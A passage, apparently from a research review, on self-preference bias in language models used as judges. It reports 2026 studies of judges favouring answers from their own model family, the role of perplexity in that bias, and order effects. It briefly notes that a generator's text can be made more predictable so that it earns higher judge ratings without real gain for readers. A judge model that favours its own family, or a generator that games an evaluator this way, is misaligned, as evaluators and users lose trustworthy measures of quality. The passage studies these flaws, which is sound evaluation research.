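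*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to families of models. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four, and no model judged its own text. The researchers measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family, because checking whether a judge supports its own family more than the others mostly reveals which family writes the best answers. Every family got more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

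Answers from a judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2.0 under that judge, compared with about 4.0 for other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They describe this as an association, since related models may share other habits that make their text predictable to each other. The order of the answers was a larger problem. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

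Making a generator's text more predictable can improve both its perplexity and its ratings from a judge model without any gain for readers. This risk is greatest when the judge and the generator come from the same model family. Agreement between perplexity and the judge's ratings is therefore weaker evidence of quality than agreement between either one and human ratings.

However, predictability explains only part of the bias, so correcting a judge's ratings for perplexity would leave some of its biases in place. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were all highly predictable to the judge. Self-preference, on a measure where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 for computer code, though only 1.03 for medical questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that chose between answers in different languages, and found correlations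 of only −0.3 to −0.4 between their preferences and the difference in log-perplexity. With that difference held fixed, a judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese alternative than over an English one.
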